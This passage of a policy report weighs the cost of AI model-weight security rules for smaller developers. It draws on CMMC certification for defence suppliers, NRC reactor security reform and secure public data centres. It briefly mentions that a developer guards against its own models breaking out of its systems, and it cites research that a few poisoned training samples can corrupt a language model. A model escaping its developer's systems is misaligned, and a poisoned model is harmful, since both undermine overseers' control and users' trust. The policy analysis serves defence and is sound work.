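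Reassigned engineers cannot replace most of the rare specialists. In the spring effort, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. Good software engineers can do this work with guidance from a few experts, but they are much less likely to recognise a foreign agent or find a hidden component on a circuit board.

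A startup would also have less of this work to do, because part of Anthropic's effort went into retiring old infrastructure, which a new company doesn't have. Anthropic's ability to reassign 150 people is an advantage in an emergency, but it doesn't mean every entrant needs that many.

### Whether AI can replace the experts

AI models became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, which could reduce the number of specialists a developer needs. In the best-known example, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. R&D World (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400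 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

These results are strong evidence that AI can do some work that once required an expert. Mythos could also combine several flaws and write programs to exploit them, which is part of simulating a realistic attack. Mathur says Claude is also helping Anthropic write replacements for outside software. Both uses could greatly help a startup with few engineers, especially since writing secure tools is largely a fixed cost.

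However, somebody still has to check and install the fixes. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. If each took one working day, one person would need about 80 years to fix them all. A startup with a tenth as many issues would need about eight people for a year. AI can do some of this work, but a careless fix may create another flaw, and a company under attack by a state has good reason to check important changes carefully.

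AI is a poorer substitute for staff whose work involves people or physical objects. It can flag unusual employee behaviour, but an investigator has to find out whether a researcher is spying or just working late. It can analyse readings from a shielded room, but someone has to take the measurements. AI can also find many software flaws without proving that none remain, so high-assurance software still needs mathematical proofs and people who can judge whether those proofs cover the right risks.

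AI also creates new security work. Anthropic says it now has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as attackers using models to break in. Developers may therefore need fewer experts for each task but have more tasks.

The best tools went first to a small group that included some of the largest companies. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia were among the Glasswing partners, and OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved organisations. Mozilla's participation shows that size was not the only criterion. Companies outside the programme also benefit when its members repair widely used software, but those repairs don't fix flaws in a startup's own code.

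A startup can use a publicly available model to look for such flaws, but it may not be able to test them fully. Anthropic's generally released models have filters that block requests for malware and offensive exploits, while selected partners can use versions with fewer restrictions. The filters make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but they also make it harder for a startup that isn't a selected partner to simulate a serious attack on its own systems.

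An entrant that wants unrestricted access may have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI, the companies it hopes to compete with, and might also have to send them information about its code and weaknesses. An entrant close to the frontier may have a model of its own that can find many of the same flaws. But it would have to protect that model during training, before it could use it as a security expert.

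## What cybersecurity rules did to small US defence suppliers

Small companies that make parts for the US armed forces have already faced scarce inspectors, expensive consultants and security costs they must pay before their first sale. Since the end of 2017, the US Department of Defense has required every supplier that handles its sensitive documents to meet a common security standard. It later designed a system of outside certification to check compliance. In July 2026 it suspended that certification, saying that the cost was driving small firms away. The department had published estimates of what certification would cost small and larger firms, which can be used to test whether security rules favour large companies.

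### From self-attestation to certification

Most of these documents are "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as an engineering drawing of an aircraft part. A supplier that handles them has to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, but for years the Pentagon mostly took suppliers' word that they did. A supplier that fell short could write a plan to fix the problems later. Some of these plans had no deadline, which delayed full compliance for years.

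A 2019 audit of contractors' networks by the Department of Defense's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently apply the required security measures. The department's final certification rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), cites this audit as evidence that self-attestation, in which a company vouches for its own security, had failed.

The Department of Defense announced CMMC in 2019. A first version took effect in November 2020 and drew about 750 public comments. The department then cut the number of levels from five to three. It published the final rule in October 2024, then issued a second rule to put the requirements into contracts (Department of Defense, 2025).

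| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information, where well-resourced attackers such as states are likely to want it | The same 110 and, according to JD Supra, 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

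The government could not check every supplier itself. By 2024 its assessors had examined 357 organisations out of about 220,000 contractors and subcontractors. The department therefore gave Level 2 assessments to private assessors, whom suppliers hire at market prices. A supplier that meets at least 80% of the standard can get a conditional pass and has 180 days to fix the rest.

### What the Pentagon expected it to cost

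The department estimated the cost of each level for a small firm and for a larger one. The size limit for a "small" firm varies by industry.

| | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, one year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside certification, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 assessment, three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
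| Level 3 initial security work | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 upkeep, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

The Level 1 and Level 2 figures cover only the cost of checking compliance. The department left out the cost of the security measures because suppliers should already have had them in place. It also assumed that every firm would pass on the first attempt.

A larger firm pays only 13% more than a small one for Level 2 certification, so the cost is almost fixed. Certification would cost a supplier with $2 million in annual sales about 1.7% of those sales, compared with 0.02% for a supplier with $200 million.

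But the department expected the larger firm's staff to spend about 634 hours preparing for the assessment, taking part in it and reporting the results, compared with about 298 hours for the small firm. The costs are close because the larger firm has its own security staff, who cost an average of $91 an hour. The small firm has to hire consultants at $260 an hour and use its director's time, so its average is $232. At the larger firm's rate, the small firm's 298 hours would cost about $27,000 instead of $69,000.

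Much of the small firm's disadvantage at Level 2 therefore comes from having no security staff of its own. Cheaper outside help would reduce that part of the disadvantage, but it would not reduce fixed costs, which stay the same whoever does the work.

### Why a steep rise can still hide a fixed cost

At Level 3, by contrast, the security work and upkeep over the first three years come to $4.17 million for a small firm and $33.46 million for a larger one, about eight times as much. Large firms may therefore have little cost advantage, depending on how much bigger the larger firm is.

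Suppose the cost has a fixed part and a part that grows in proportion to size. If the larger firm is *r* times as big as the small one and pays eight times as much, then

fixed share of the small firm's cost = (*r* − 8)/(*r* − 1).

| Size of the larger firm compared with the small one | Fixed share of the small firm's cost |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 0% |
| 10 times | 22% |
| 30 times | 76% |
| 100 times | 93% |

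If the larger firm is eight times as big, both pay the same share of their sales. If it is 100 times as big, nearly all of the small firm's cost is fixed, and the small firm pays a share of its sales about 12 times the larger firm's. Defence contractors range from workshops with a handful of employees to companies with more than 100,000, so large differences in size are common. But the department expected few firms to need Level 3, and the small firms that do may be bigger than a typical small supplier.

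The Level 3 estimates also deserve less trust than the others. The department calculated its Level 2 figures from hours and wages, but took the Level 3 engineering costs from its own experts without showing how they estimated those costs.

### What small firms say they pay

Small firms report costs much higher than the rule's estimates. The head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The quote covered preparation, the outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass, and came to just under $40,000 per employee. If such a firm makes a 10% profit on defence work, it needs about $670,000 of defence sales a year to recover the cost over the three years a certificate lasts.

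The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), a federal agency that supports small firms, estimated that the total cost of compliance can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The agency didn't explain in its announcement how it calculated these figures. They are much higher than the Pentagon's, presumably because they include the cost of the security measures themselves.

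The two figures differ by about $205,000, so by the SBA's estimate, abolishing outside assessment would save a small firm about a third of its bill. The firm would still have to pay the other two-thirds to meet the standard.

### The suspension

The first phase of CMMC relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have made outside certification a general condition for winning contracts that involve controlled unclassified information. On 13 July the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and gave a task force 60 days to propose reforms.

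The department also told its contracting officers to remove outside certification and Level 3 from contracts and calls for bids, as National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* explains. Suppliers must still meet the 110 requirements, but the department now relies on suppliers' self-assessments and occasional government checks.

The SBA had warned that more than 120,000 small businesses would have to comply with the second phase, with only about 100 approved assessors to serve them. The queue would have been shorter than that, because some of those businesses could have assessed themselves. The 2024 rule projected only 517 certifications in the first year and about 2,600 in the second, and estimated that assessing a small firm would take a team of three about a week. If 100 assessors each had one such team and worked 48 weeks a year, they could certify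 4,800 firms a year. That would have been enough for the first two years' projections, but certifying 120,000 firms would have taken 25 years. Neither the Pentagon nor the SBA said in July how many firms already had a certificate.

In July the Pentagon also asked the industry for advice, in seven questions listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy. It asked firms for their five "most prohibitive cost drivers", administrative burdens or operational challenges. It also asked which measures reduce risk the most and which create the most paperwork for the least security. The answers could help the department write a cheaper rule that protects documents just as well.

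The department received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and critics of the programme stressed its effect on small firms. Firms with a grievance are more likely to answer such a request, so the responses are weak evidence about suppliers in general.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the task force had since set out several short- and medium-term steps. According to SmartCert's head, the task force concluded that marking sensitive documents more clearly would do most to reduce the number of firms that have to pay. Suppliers often receive packages in which only a few files are sensitive, but the markings are so unclear that the suppliers protect every file.

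Outside certification was still on hold in mid-November. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who suspended it, became acting national cyber director that month. It was unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

### Large customers can keep a rule alive

A supplier may still need a certificate if a bigger company asks for one. Many small firms sell to prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon and can set their own conditions. In a survey from the summer of 2026, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 39.5% had yet to decide. Of all the firms surveyed, 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed it or slowed down.

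Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments and gains if firms keep buying them. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, which reports the results, doesn't give the number of respondents. Several of the percentages match a sample of only 64 firms, in which the 20.3% that had paused spending on certification would be 13 firms and the 3.1% that had reduced it would be two. The survey also covered only current contractors, so it missed any firm that had already left defence work.

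### Whether small suppliers left

The Pentagon and the SBA both say that CMMC was pushing small firms out of defence work. Davies said that high costs and a shortage of assessors were "actively forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*. But neither agency said in its July announcement how many firms had left. The two statements also rest on largely the same evidence, because the Pentagon cites reports from the SBA, whose announcement relies on what small businesses told it, including during a tour of manufacturers and through a telephone hotline for complaints about regulation.

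A large effect is also harder to show because few firms can have lost work by failing outside certification, which never became a general requirement. Some may have left defence work because they expected the requirement, or because a contract or a prime contractor required certification early.

Small firms were also leaving long before CMMC. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2021 that the number of small businesses winning Pentagon contracts fell by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, although spending on small businesses rose. The first version of CMMC took effect later, so it cannot explain the fall. The 2017 deadline for the 110 requirements may have contributed, but so may many other things, such as mergers and larger contracts.

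To isolate the effect of CMMC, someone would have to compare suppliers that the rule covers with similar ones that it exempts. The rule exempts contracts that are only for ordinary commercial products, so firms that sell these could serve as a comparison group:

effect of the rule = change among covered firms − change among exempt firms.

If the number of covered firms fell by 20% over some period and the number of exempt firms fell by 15%, the rule would account for about five percentage points of the decline among covered firms, provided that nothing else affected the two groups differently. The Pentagon could start such a count from its figure for fiscal years 2019 to 2021, when an average of 23,475 small firms a year won contracts that included its main cybersecurity clause.

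CMMC therefore probably deterred some small firms, since a $200,000 bill is more than many of them could earn back from defence work. But the evidence doesn't show whether it deterred hundreds or tens of thousands.

### What the country gave up

The Pentagon's position changed completely in less than two years. When small firms complained about the draft rule, it rejected requests to exempt them and answered that higher security costs were "simply a component of doing business anywhere in the world". It added that a document stolen from a small company does just as much damage, and that a business unable to meet the standard should not receive sensitive documents. Much the same reasoning underlies the view that only developers who can protect a frontier model should train one.

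When the department suspended certification, it returned to the method that the 2019 audit had found inadequate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that suppliers' self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026, while suppliers doubted that the scores were accurate. Such evidence often comes from companies with something to sell. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) names two vendors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, as the publishers of that month's surveys of contractors.

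The government can still punish suppliers that lie about their security. In November 2026, the related defence and aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had claimed payment knowing their security fell short of requirements. The allegations included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments over nearly seven years, but no specific theft of data, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

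Such a penalty deters cheating only if companies are likely enough to get caught. A company that could save $1 million by neglecting security and risked a $13 million penalty would still come out ahead on average if its chance of getting caught was below about 8%. Outside inspections raise that chance, and inspectors can find a weakness before a thief does.

### Cheaper checks for cloud services

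The US government also checks the security of cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP. A defence supplier that keeps sensitive documents in the cloud must use a service that meets FedRAMP's "Moderate" standard or an equivalent. One approval can serve every agency and supplier that uses the service, so the cloud company spreads the cost over many customers. Under CMMC, each supplier instead pays for an assessment of its own systems.

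FedRAMP has its own barriers to entry. A cloud company has traditionally needed a government agency to sponsor it, much as a company needs a sponsor for a security clearance. Some commenters on the CMMC rule complained that too few approved services were available. FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that began in 2025, aims to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks and let companies apply without a sponsor.

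FedRAMP's redesign is meant to reduce the cost of its check, while the Pentagon has paused its main check. Automated checks suit only part of AI security, because software can confirm thousands of times a day that a server encrypts its files but cannot tell whether a guard let in a stranger.

### How far the case applies to frontier AI

A frontier developer could easily afford CMMC. Level 3 would cost a larger firm about $25 million in the first year, or 1.3% of a $2 billion compute budget. But Level 3 is far less demanding than SL5. Its 134 requirements protect documents on fairly ordinary computer systems and don't call for specially designed chips or shielded data centres. The CMMC costs that worry a company with five employees are therefore weak evidence about whether SL5 would stop a developer from reaching the frontier.

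Defence suppliers can also leave their market more easily than frontier AI developers could. A machine shop that finds the Pentagon's rules too expensive can keep making tractor parts. If a government made security a condition of training, a developer that couldn't comply would have to stop training frontier models. Some developers would therefore accept costs that would make a defence supplier leave, but those that dropped out would lose far more than a supplier does.

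The problem of unclear markings should be smaller in AI. One manufacturer told the November hearing that an engineering drawing is hard to divide into sensitive and harmless parts, because removing the sensitive details makes it useless to the workshop. Model weights are a distinct set of files, so regulators can specify exactly what must be protected. The problem would return if a mandate also covered the know-how spread across a developer's documents and conversations.

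Inspectors could become a bottleneck in AI even with only a few developers to check. CMMC assessors examine fairly standard systems, but an SL5 inspector would need rare skills that developers are already competing to hire. A newcomer might have to wait for its first inspection while inspectors check an incumbent's tenth data centre.

The suspension could also affect how companies respond to future security rules. Some commenters on the 2024 rule said that companies had put off complying until they knew the final requirements. Those that also put off certification until July 2026 saved the money, at least for a while. Suppose a developer can spend $500 million now to prepare for a mandate, and would lose $800 million if the mandate took effect and it wasn't ready. Preparing is worthwhile if the mandate is certain, but if the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will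 drop it, the expected loss from waiting falls to $480 million and waiting is cheaper. The incentive to wait matters more for SL5 than for CMMC, because buildings and chips take years to prepare.

The closest match to small defence suppliers may be the firms that supply frontier developers. CMMC applies to subcontractors that handle the protected information at every level of the supply chain, and the manufacturer at the hearing feared losing specialist suppliers, such as heat treatment firms, that couldn't meet the standard. A strict AI mandate might similarly cover the small firms that maintain a data centre's cooling or write its specialised software. If some of them gave up the work, every developer would have fewer suppliers to choose from. A large developer could pay for a supplier's certification or bring the work in-house, but an entrant might have to wait until another supplier qualified.

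## What small nuclear reactors show about scaling security rules

When the Pentagon refused to exempt small suppliers from its cybersecurity rule, it argued that a document stolen from a small company does as much damage as one stolen from a large company. That argument is weaker for nuclear reactors, because a small reactor usually holds less radioactive material than a large one, so an attack on it may do less harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, is therefore trying to replace security rules written for large plants with rules based on the harm an attack could cause.

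### Ten guards at every plant

The main security rule for American nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.55, took its current form in 2009. Much of it resembles orders that the NRC issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements*. The NRC describes the strongest attack that a plant's own defences must be able to stop, which it calls the "design basis threat".

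Under eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, each plant must determine how many armed responders it needs, with a minimum of ten. They must be inside the protected area at all times and have no other duties that could interfere with their response. The plant also needs a bullet-resisting control room and someone on site at all hours to direct the security force. None of these requirements depends on how much electricity the plant produces.

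Filling ten posts around the clock takes at least 42 full-time employees, before allowing for training, illness and holidays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant employs 50 people for this at $150,000 each, or $7.5 million a year. If *G* is the yearly cost of the guards and *P* the plant's capacity in megawatts, and the plant runs 90% of the 8,760 hours in a year, then

guard cost per megawatt-hour = *G*/(*P* × 8,760 × 0.9).

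| Capacity | Electricity produced in a year | Guard cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 7.9 million megawatt-hours | $0.95 |
| 300 megawatts | 2.4 million megawatt-hours | $3.17 |
| 50 megawatts | 394,000 megawatt-hours | $19 |
| 5 megawatts | 39,000 megawatt-hours | $190 |

If electricity sells for $60 per megawatt-hour, guards would cost less than 2% of the largest plant's revenue, almost a third of the 50-megawatt plant's, and three times the smallest plant's revenue.

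The ten-responder minimum causes only part of this disadvantage. Suppose the 1,000-megawatt plant needs 25 responders and the 50-megawatt plant needs four. The minimum doesn't affect the large plant, but it makes the small one pay for six extra posts. With five employees per post, guards cost the large plant $2.40 per megawatt-hour and the small one $19, about eight times as much. Without the minimum, the small plant would pay $7.60, still about three times the large plant's cost.

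An operator can also spread the cost by putting several small reactors on one site. If twelve 50-megawatt reactors shared a protected area and ten responders were enough, the guards would cost about $1.60 per megawatt-hour.

### From a head count to a test of harm

The current rule is somewhat flexible because the NRC can accept an alternative measure that protects a plant at least as well as the original requirement. But this helps operators that have found a better way to protect their reactors more than it helps operators whose reactors need less protection.

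The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (August 2024) proposed standard alternatives to existing physical security requirements. They would apply to small reactors cooled by ordinary water, as existing American plants are, and to reactors of any size that use a different technology. The NRC wanted to make licensing more predictable and reduce the number of exemptions developers had to request.

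A broader licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Marshall and Camacho (2026) note in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* that the existing rules were designed for larger water-cooled reactors. Part 53 is optional, covers many kinds of reactor, and has security requirements that the NRC describes as graded. Applicants who use it can follow either 10 CFR 73.55 or 10 CFR 73.100, a newer security rule for advanced plants. The NRC says the two rules differ largely because the designers of existing plants did not consider security at the start. A reactor designer can now build protection in, as can a new AI developer planning its first data centre.

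The most important change is still a proposal. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would remove the ten-responder minimum for every plant, large or small, though operators would still have to show how many responders they need. The proposal follows President Trump's May 2025 order that the NRC revise its regulations wholesale and, specifically, reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its reactor security rules.

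The proposal would also let an operator choose a test based on consequences. The operator looks for "target sets", groups of equipment and staff actions whose loss could lead to a release of radiation. A target set might consist of the main cooling pumps and their backups. The NRC would call it achievable if it met three conditions:

1. Attackers as strong as the design basis threat could disable it.
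2. Once the attackers had been stopped, staff could not limit the damage in time.
3. The resulting release would exceed a reference dose. The main one is 25 rem for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, roughly what an average American receives in 40 years.

| Result of the analysis | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target set, even if nobody intervenes | Nothing more under 10 CFR 73.55, though separate rules on cybersecurity, staff vetting and drug testing could still apply |
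| No achievable target set, provided that guards or staff intervene | Maintain the guards, sensors and procedures on which the result depends |
| At least one achievable target set | Run a full security programme |

The test isn't based on the plant's output, so a small reactor with a dangerous design could fail it, while a larger one that cooled itself safely after an attack could pass.

The analysis is a fixed cost too, but it may be much cheaper than permanent guards. If it cost $10 million and removed the need for the $7.5 million-a-year guard force, it would pay for itself in 16 months. A company that sells many identical reactors could reuse much of the work, although each site would need its own analysis.

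The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry and the agency $45–52 million a year. At the costs in the invented example, that would pay for ten posts at each of only six or seven plants. The estimate also includes savings on drug testing and other matters, so the NRC doesn't seem to expect most existing plants to dismiss their guards.

### What is final in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the old minimum of ten armed responders still applied to plants under 10 CFR 73.55 unless the NRC had approved an alternative.

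| Change | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53 licensing framework | Final, in effect since April |
| Reuse of data from government reactor projects | Final |
| Faster licensing hearings | Final |
| Removal of the ten-responder minimum, and the new test of harm | Proposed; final rule expected on 12 January 2027 |
| Separate licensing rule for microreactors | Proposed; final rule expected on 26 January 2027 |

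The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) had scheduled the final security rule for 23 November 2026, 18 months after the president's order. By September the date had moved to January, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The final text may also differ from the proposal. The NRC dropped two of its original ideas from its new rule on hearings, for example, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains.

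### The critics' objections

The best-known critic of the proposal is Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argues that the proposal simply aims to save reactor owners money. He particularly objects to letting plants rely on local police, who may be busy elsewhere and lack the training and resources to fight terrorists.

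When the NRC presented the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, made the case for it in general terms. He said that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would focus on credible risks "without compromising security". The proposal also limits reliance on the police, since a plant that wanted to depend entirely on outside responders would need the NRC's approval first. Whether such a plan could work depends on timing:

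time the barriers delay attackers > time responders take to arrive and stop them.

If police needed 20 minutes to arrive, a new reactor with barriers that held for 40 minutes might be able to rely on them, but an older plant where attackers could reach vital equipment in five minutes could not.

Lyman also says the proposal would allow attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant. This objection is harder to answer, because it concerns how much harm society should accept rather than how well plants are guarded. The current rule requires plants to prevent significant damage to the reactor core, even if little radiation would escape. Under the proposal, a plant could meet the standard even if an attack could destroy its core, as long as the release stayed below the reference dose.

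A rule based on results also needs reliable testing, and the NRC is reducing its role in that testing. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the commission voted to let companies lead the mock attacks that test their defences, starting in 2028. The June proposal would also halve the smaller tactical drills to two a year. Each plant would still hold at least one full mock attack a year, but each guard would take part in one every three years instead of every year. The NRC says the plants' training programmes are mature enough for this.

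The agency may also struggle to judge the new analyses. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. Checking a claim that no attack could cause a harmful release takes far more expert judgement than counting ten guards. The critics therefore have a stronger case against combining flexible rules with weaker outside checks than against the test of harm itself. The Pentagon's experience with suppliers that vouched for their own security also suggests that weak outside checks are the larger problem.

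Lyman welcomed the part of the proposal that would tighten protection against theft of some fuels. Many experimental small reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium, which could be useful to terrorists trying to build a nuclear weapon. The NRC now considers this fuel more dangerous than it previously assumed. A rule based on consequences can therefore be stricter for a small reactor than for a large one that uses ordinary fuel.

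### Why relief for AI should follow capability

Stealing a model is more like stealing nuclear fuel than sabotaging a reactor, because the thief takes something that can do harm elsewhere. The harm depends on what is stolen, not on the size of the company it was stolen from. If a startup with 100 employees trains a model as capable as an incumbent's, its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen.

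In the earlier example, a $100 million measure that cut the chance of theft by five percentage points was worth buying because a stolen model could do $20 billion of harm. The same is true for a startup that can barely afford the measure. A large reactor where an attack could do as much harm would justify the same spending. At a small reactor where an attack would do a twentieth as much harm, the measure would prevent only $50 million of harm on average and wouldn't be worth buying.

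Dividing one large reactor's fuel among twenty small reactors leaves less at each site, but copying a model to twenty data centres puts the complete model at each, so every site needs full protection.

Relief from an AI security rule should therefore depend on the model's capability. A small developer could have lighter duties for a model well behind the frontier, and so could a large developer for its older models, but a startup with a frontier model could not. Some AI laws use revenue or compute thresholds, which are easier to apply than a capability test but can miss a dangerous model from a small company.

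The NRC would grant its broadest exemption only to a reactor that stays within the dose limit without anyone intervening. A regulator should likewise test an AI model without its safety training or monitoring, because a thief can remove the training and avoid the monitoring.

But assessing a model is harder than assessing a reactor. Engineers can estimate a radiation dose from the amount of fuel and how it might escape. Tests of an AI model may miss abilities that only appear after further training, and the developer has a reason not to look for them. A regulator would need to leave a margin for error and repeat the tests. It could also relax the requirements once anyone can download an equally capable model, since a thief would then gain little from stealing the protected one.

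A developer's size can still affect how it meets the standard. The draft SL5 standard requires two people with the highest clearance to be in a secure area at all times, a fixed staffing rule much like the ten-responder minimum. A developer with a single small site might be able to show that shutting down at night and locking the weights away would be just as safe as keeping a night crew. The acceptable chance of theft would stay the same, but the developer would pay less to stay within it.

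Such savings would not remove the cost of secure chips, software and buildings. If the rules depended on a model's capability, most small developers would avoid this cost, but the few that reached the frontier would still have to pay it. Those few would need cheaper ways to meet the standard, because lowering it for them would make it easier for spies to steal an equally dangerous model.

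## Whether governments can supply secure computing to smaller developers

A government could make a full security standard cheaper to meet for the few startups that reach the frontier by paying the fixed cost once and letting them use a shared facility. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of $500 million, five startups would together spend $2.5 billion designing and setting up their own protection. The shared facility might cost little more than $500 million, plus the cost of keeping the five startups' work separate.

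A government could share the cost in three ways:

- It could build secure data centres where developers train or run their models.
- It could lend developers its specialists in attack simulation, staff vetting and threat intelligence.
- It could publish designs and pay for components, such as secure chips and software, that any developer can use.

Building data centres would save a startup the most money, but it would also take the longest and give the government the most control.

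### Plans for secure public data centres

The most detailed plan is Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It has three stages:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, would carry out a feasibility study with the Departments of Defense and Energy. The study would cover construction, legal powers and ways of running the site.
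2. One of the two departments would set up small pilot facilities to test the protections and train staff.
3. The government would build full-scale SL5 data centres together with private companies.

The pilots would also run sensitive models for government clients and provide emergency hosting for models whose developers realised only after training how badly they needed protection. A startup in that position would have no time to build its own SL5 site.

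The government would own the full-scale facilities and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where universities and companies operate public sites under contract. Small developers could benefit greatly, because they would not have to raise tens of billions of dollars for construction. But the plan is meant to protect strategically important AI and reserves no capacity for entrants. The government would have to coordinate the work with frontier developers, chip makers and cloud companies, so incumbents would be involved from the start.

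According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the SL5 Task Force intends to build prototype protections for whole clusters of chips and to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The task force has no plans for a public data centre. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, leaves open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough for SL5 or will need government help.

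### What a facility for running models leaves unsolved

RAND's SL5 design and Nevo's pilots are both for models that have already been trained. Training is much harder to isolate because engineers change the code and restart the run when something fails, and new data keeps arriving from outside. An entrant would therefore have to train its model elsewhere and then move it to the secure facility.

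If *p* is the chance of theft during training and *q* the chance during use, then

chance of theft overall = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If both are 20%, the overall chance is 36%. A secure facility that cut *q* to 2% would lower the overall chance to about 22%. Cutting both to 2% would lower it to about 4%.

A secure facility also cannot repair a model that someone sabotaged during training. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) cites research finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples can corrupt a language model, however large the training set. The draft SL5 standard would have developers isolate outside training data until software and people had checked it, but the task force acknowledges that reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem.

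Nevo's pilots would exclude only pretraining, the long first stage, so they might support some of the later training. An entrant could then start from a published open-weight model, which has no secrets to protect, and do only the later training inside the facility. That would require far fewer chips, but the published model would limit what the entrant could build.

### Public computers in 2026

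Governments already lend large computers to outside users, though they built them for science. A rough way to tell whether a frontier training run would fit is

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak speed achieved).

Mitch and colleagues suggest 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold for the highest-risk models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times that many. The table assumes that a developer has the whole machine to itself and achieves 40% of its peak speed. For comparison, the table includes Project Rainier, a site Amazon built for Anthropic.

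| Computer | AI chips | Main users | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | About 5,400 | British researchers and small companies | 18 months | 7 years |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 38,000 | Scientists and some companies | 7 months | 3 years |
| El Capitan, Livermore | About 44,000 | Nuclear weapons researchers | 2 months | 11 months |
| Solstice, Argonne (announced in 2025) | 100,000 | Scientists | 2 weeks | 2 months |
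| Project Rainier, Indiana | Equivalent of 471,000 | Anthropic | 6 days | 1 month |

Isambard-AI is part of Britain's public AI computing programme, and users compete for time on it. The programme's American counterpart, the National AI Research Resource pilot, pools computer time from government agencies and companies instead of relying on a single large machine, and gives it to researchers and teachers in small amounts. A startup normally needs a federal grant to apply, and no award provides nearly enough computer time for a frontier model.

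The Energy Department's laboratories run the other three public machines. Companies can apply to use Frontier, but free time is mainly for research they will publish, and they have to pay for confidential work. El Capitan isn't open to AI startups.

The operators of Isambard-AI, Frontier and El Capitan don't advertise a security level on RAND's scale. Many outside research groups log in to Isambard-AI and Frontier from their own institutions, which is close to the opposite of SL5's isolated network. El Capitan is probably the closest to SL5, because cleared staff use it for classified work on a guarded site.

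Solstice shows that a government can buy enough chips for a serious training run. But a developer would need the whole machine for months, plus time for experiments beforehand, so the scientists who use it would have to go elsewhere. Its designers would also have had to plan from the start for security against state attackers.

### Lending out specialists

Mitch and colleagues propose four kinds of cooperation between government and AI developers: security standards, intelligence sharing, attack simulation and staff vetting. The last three would build on services the US government already offers other industries.

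| Service | Who can use it now | What limits it |
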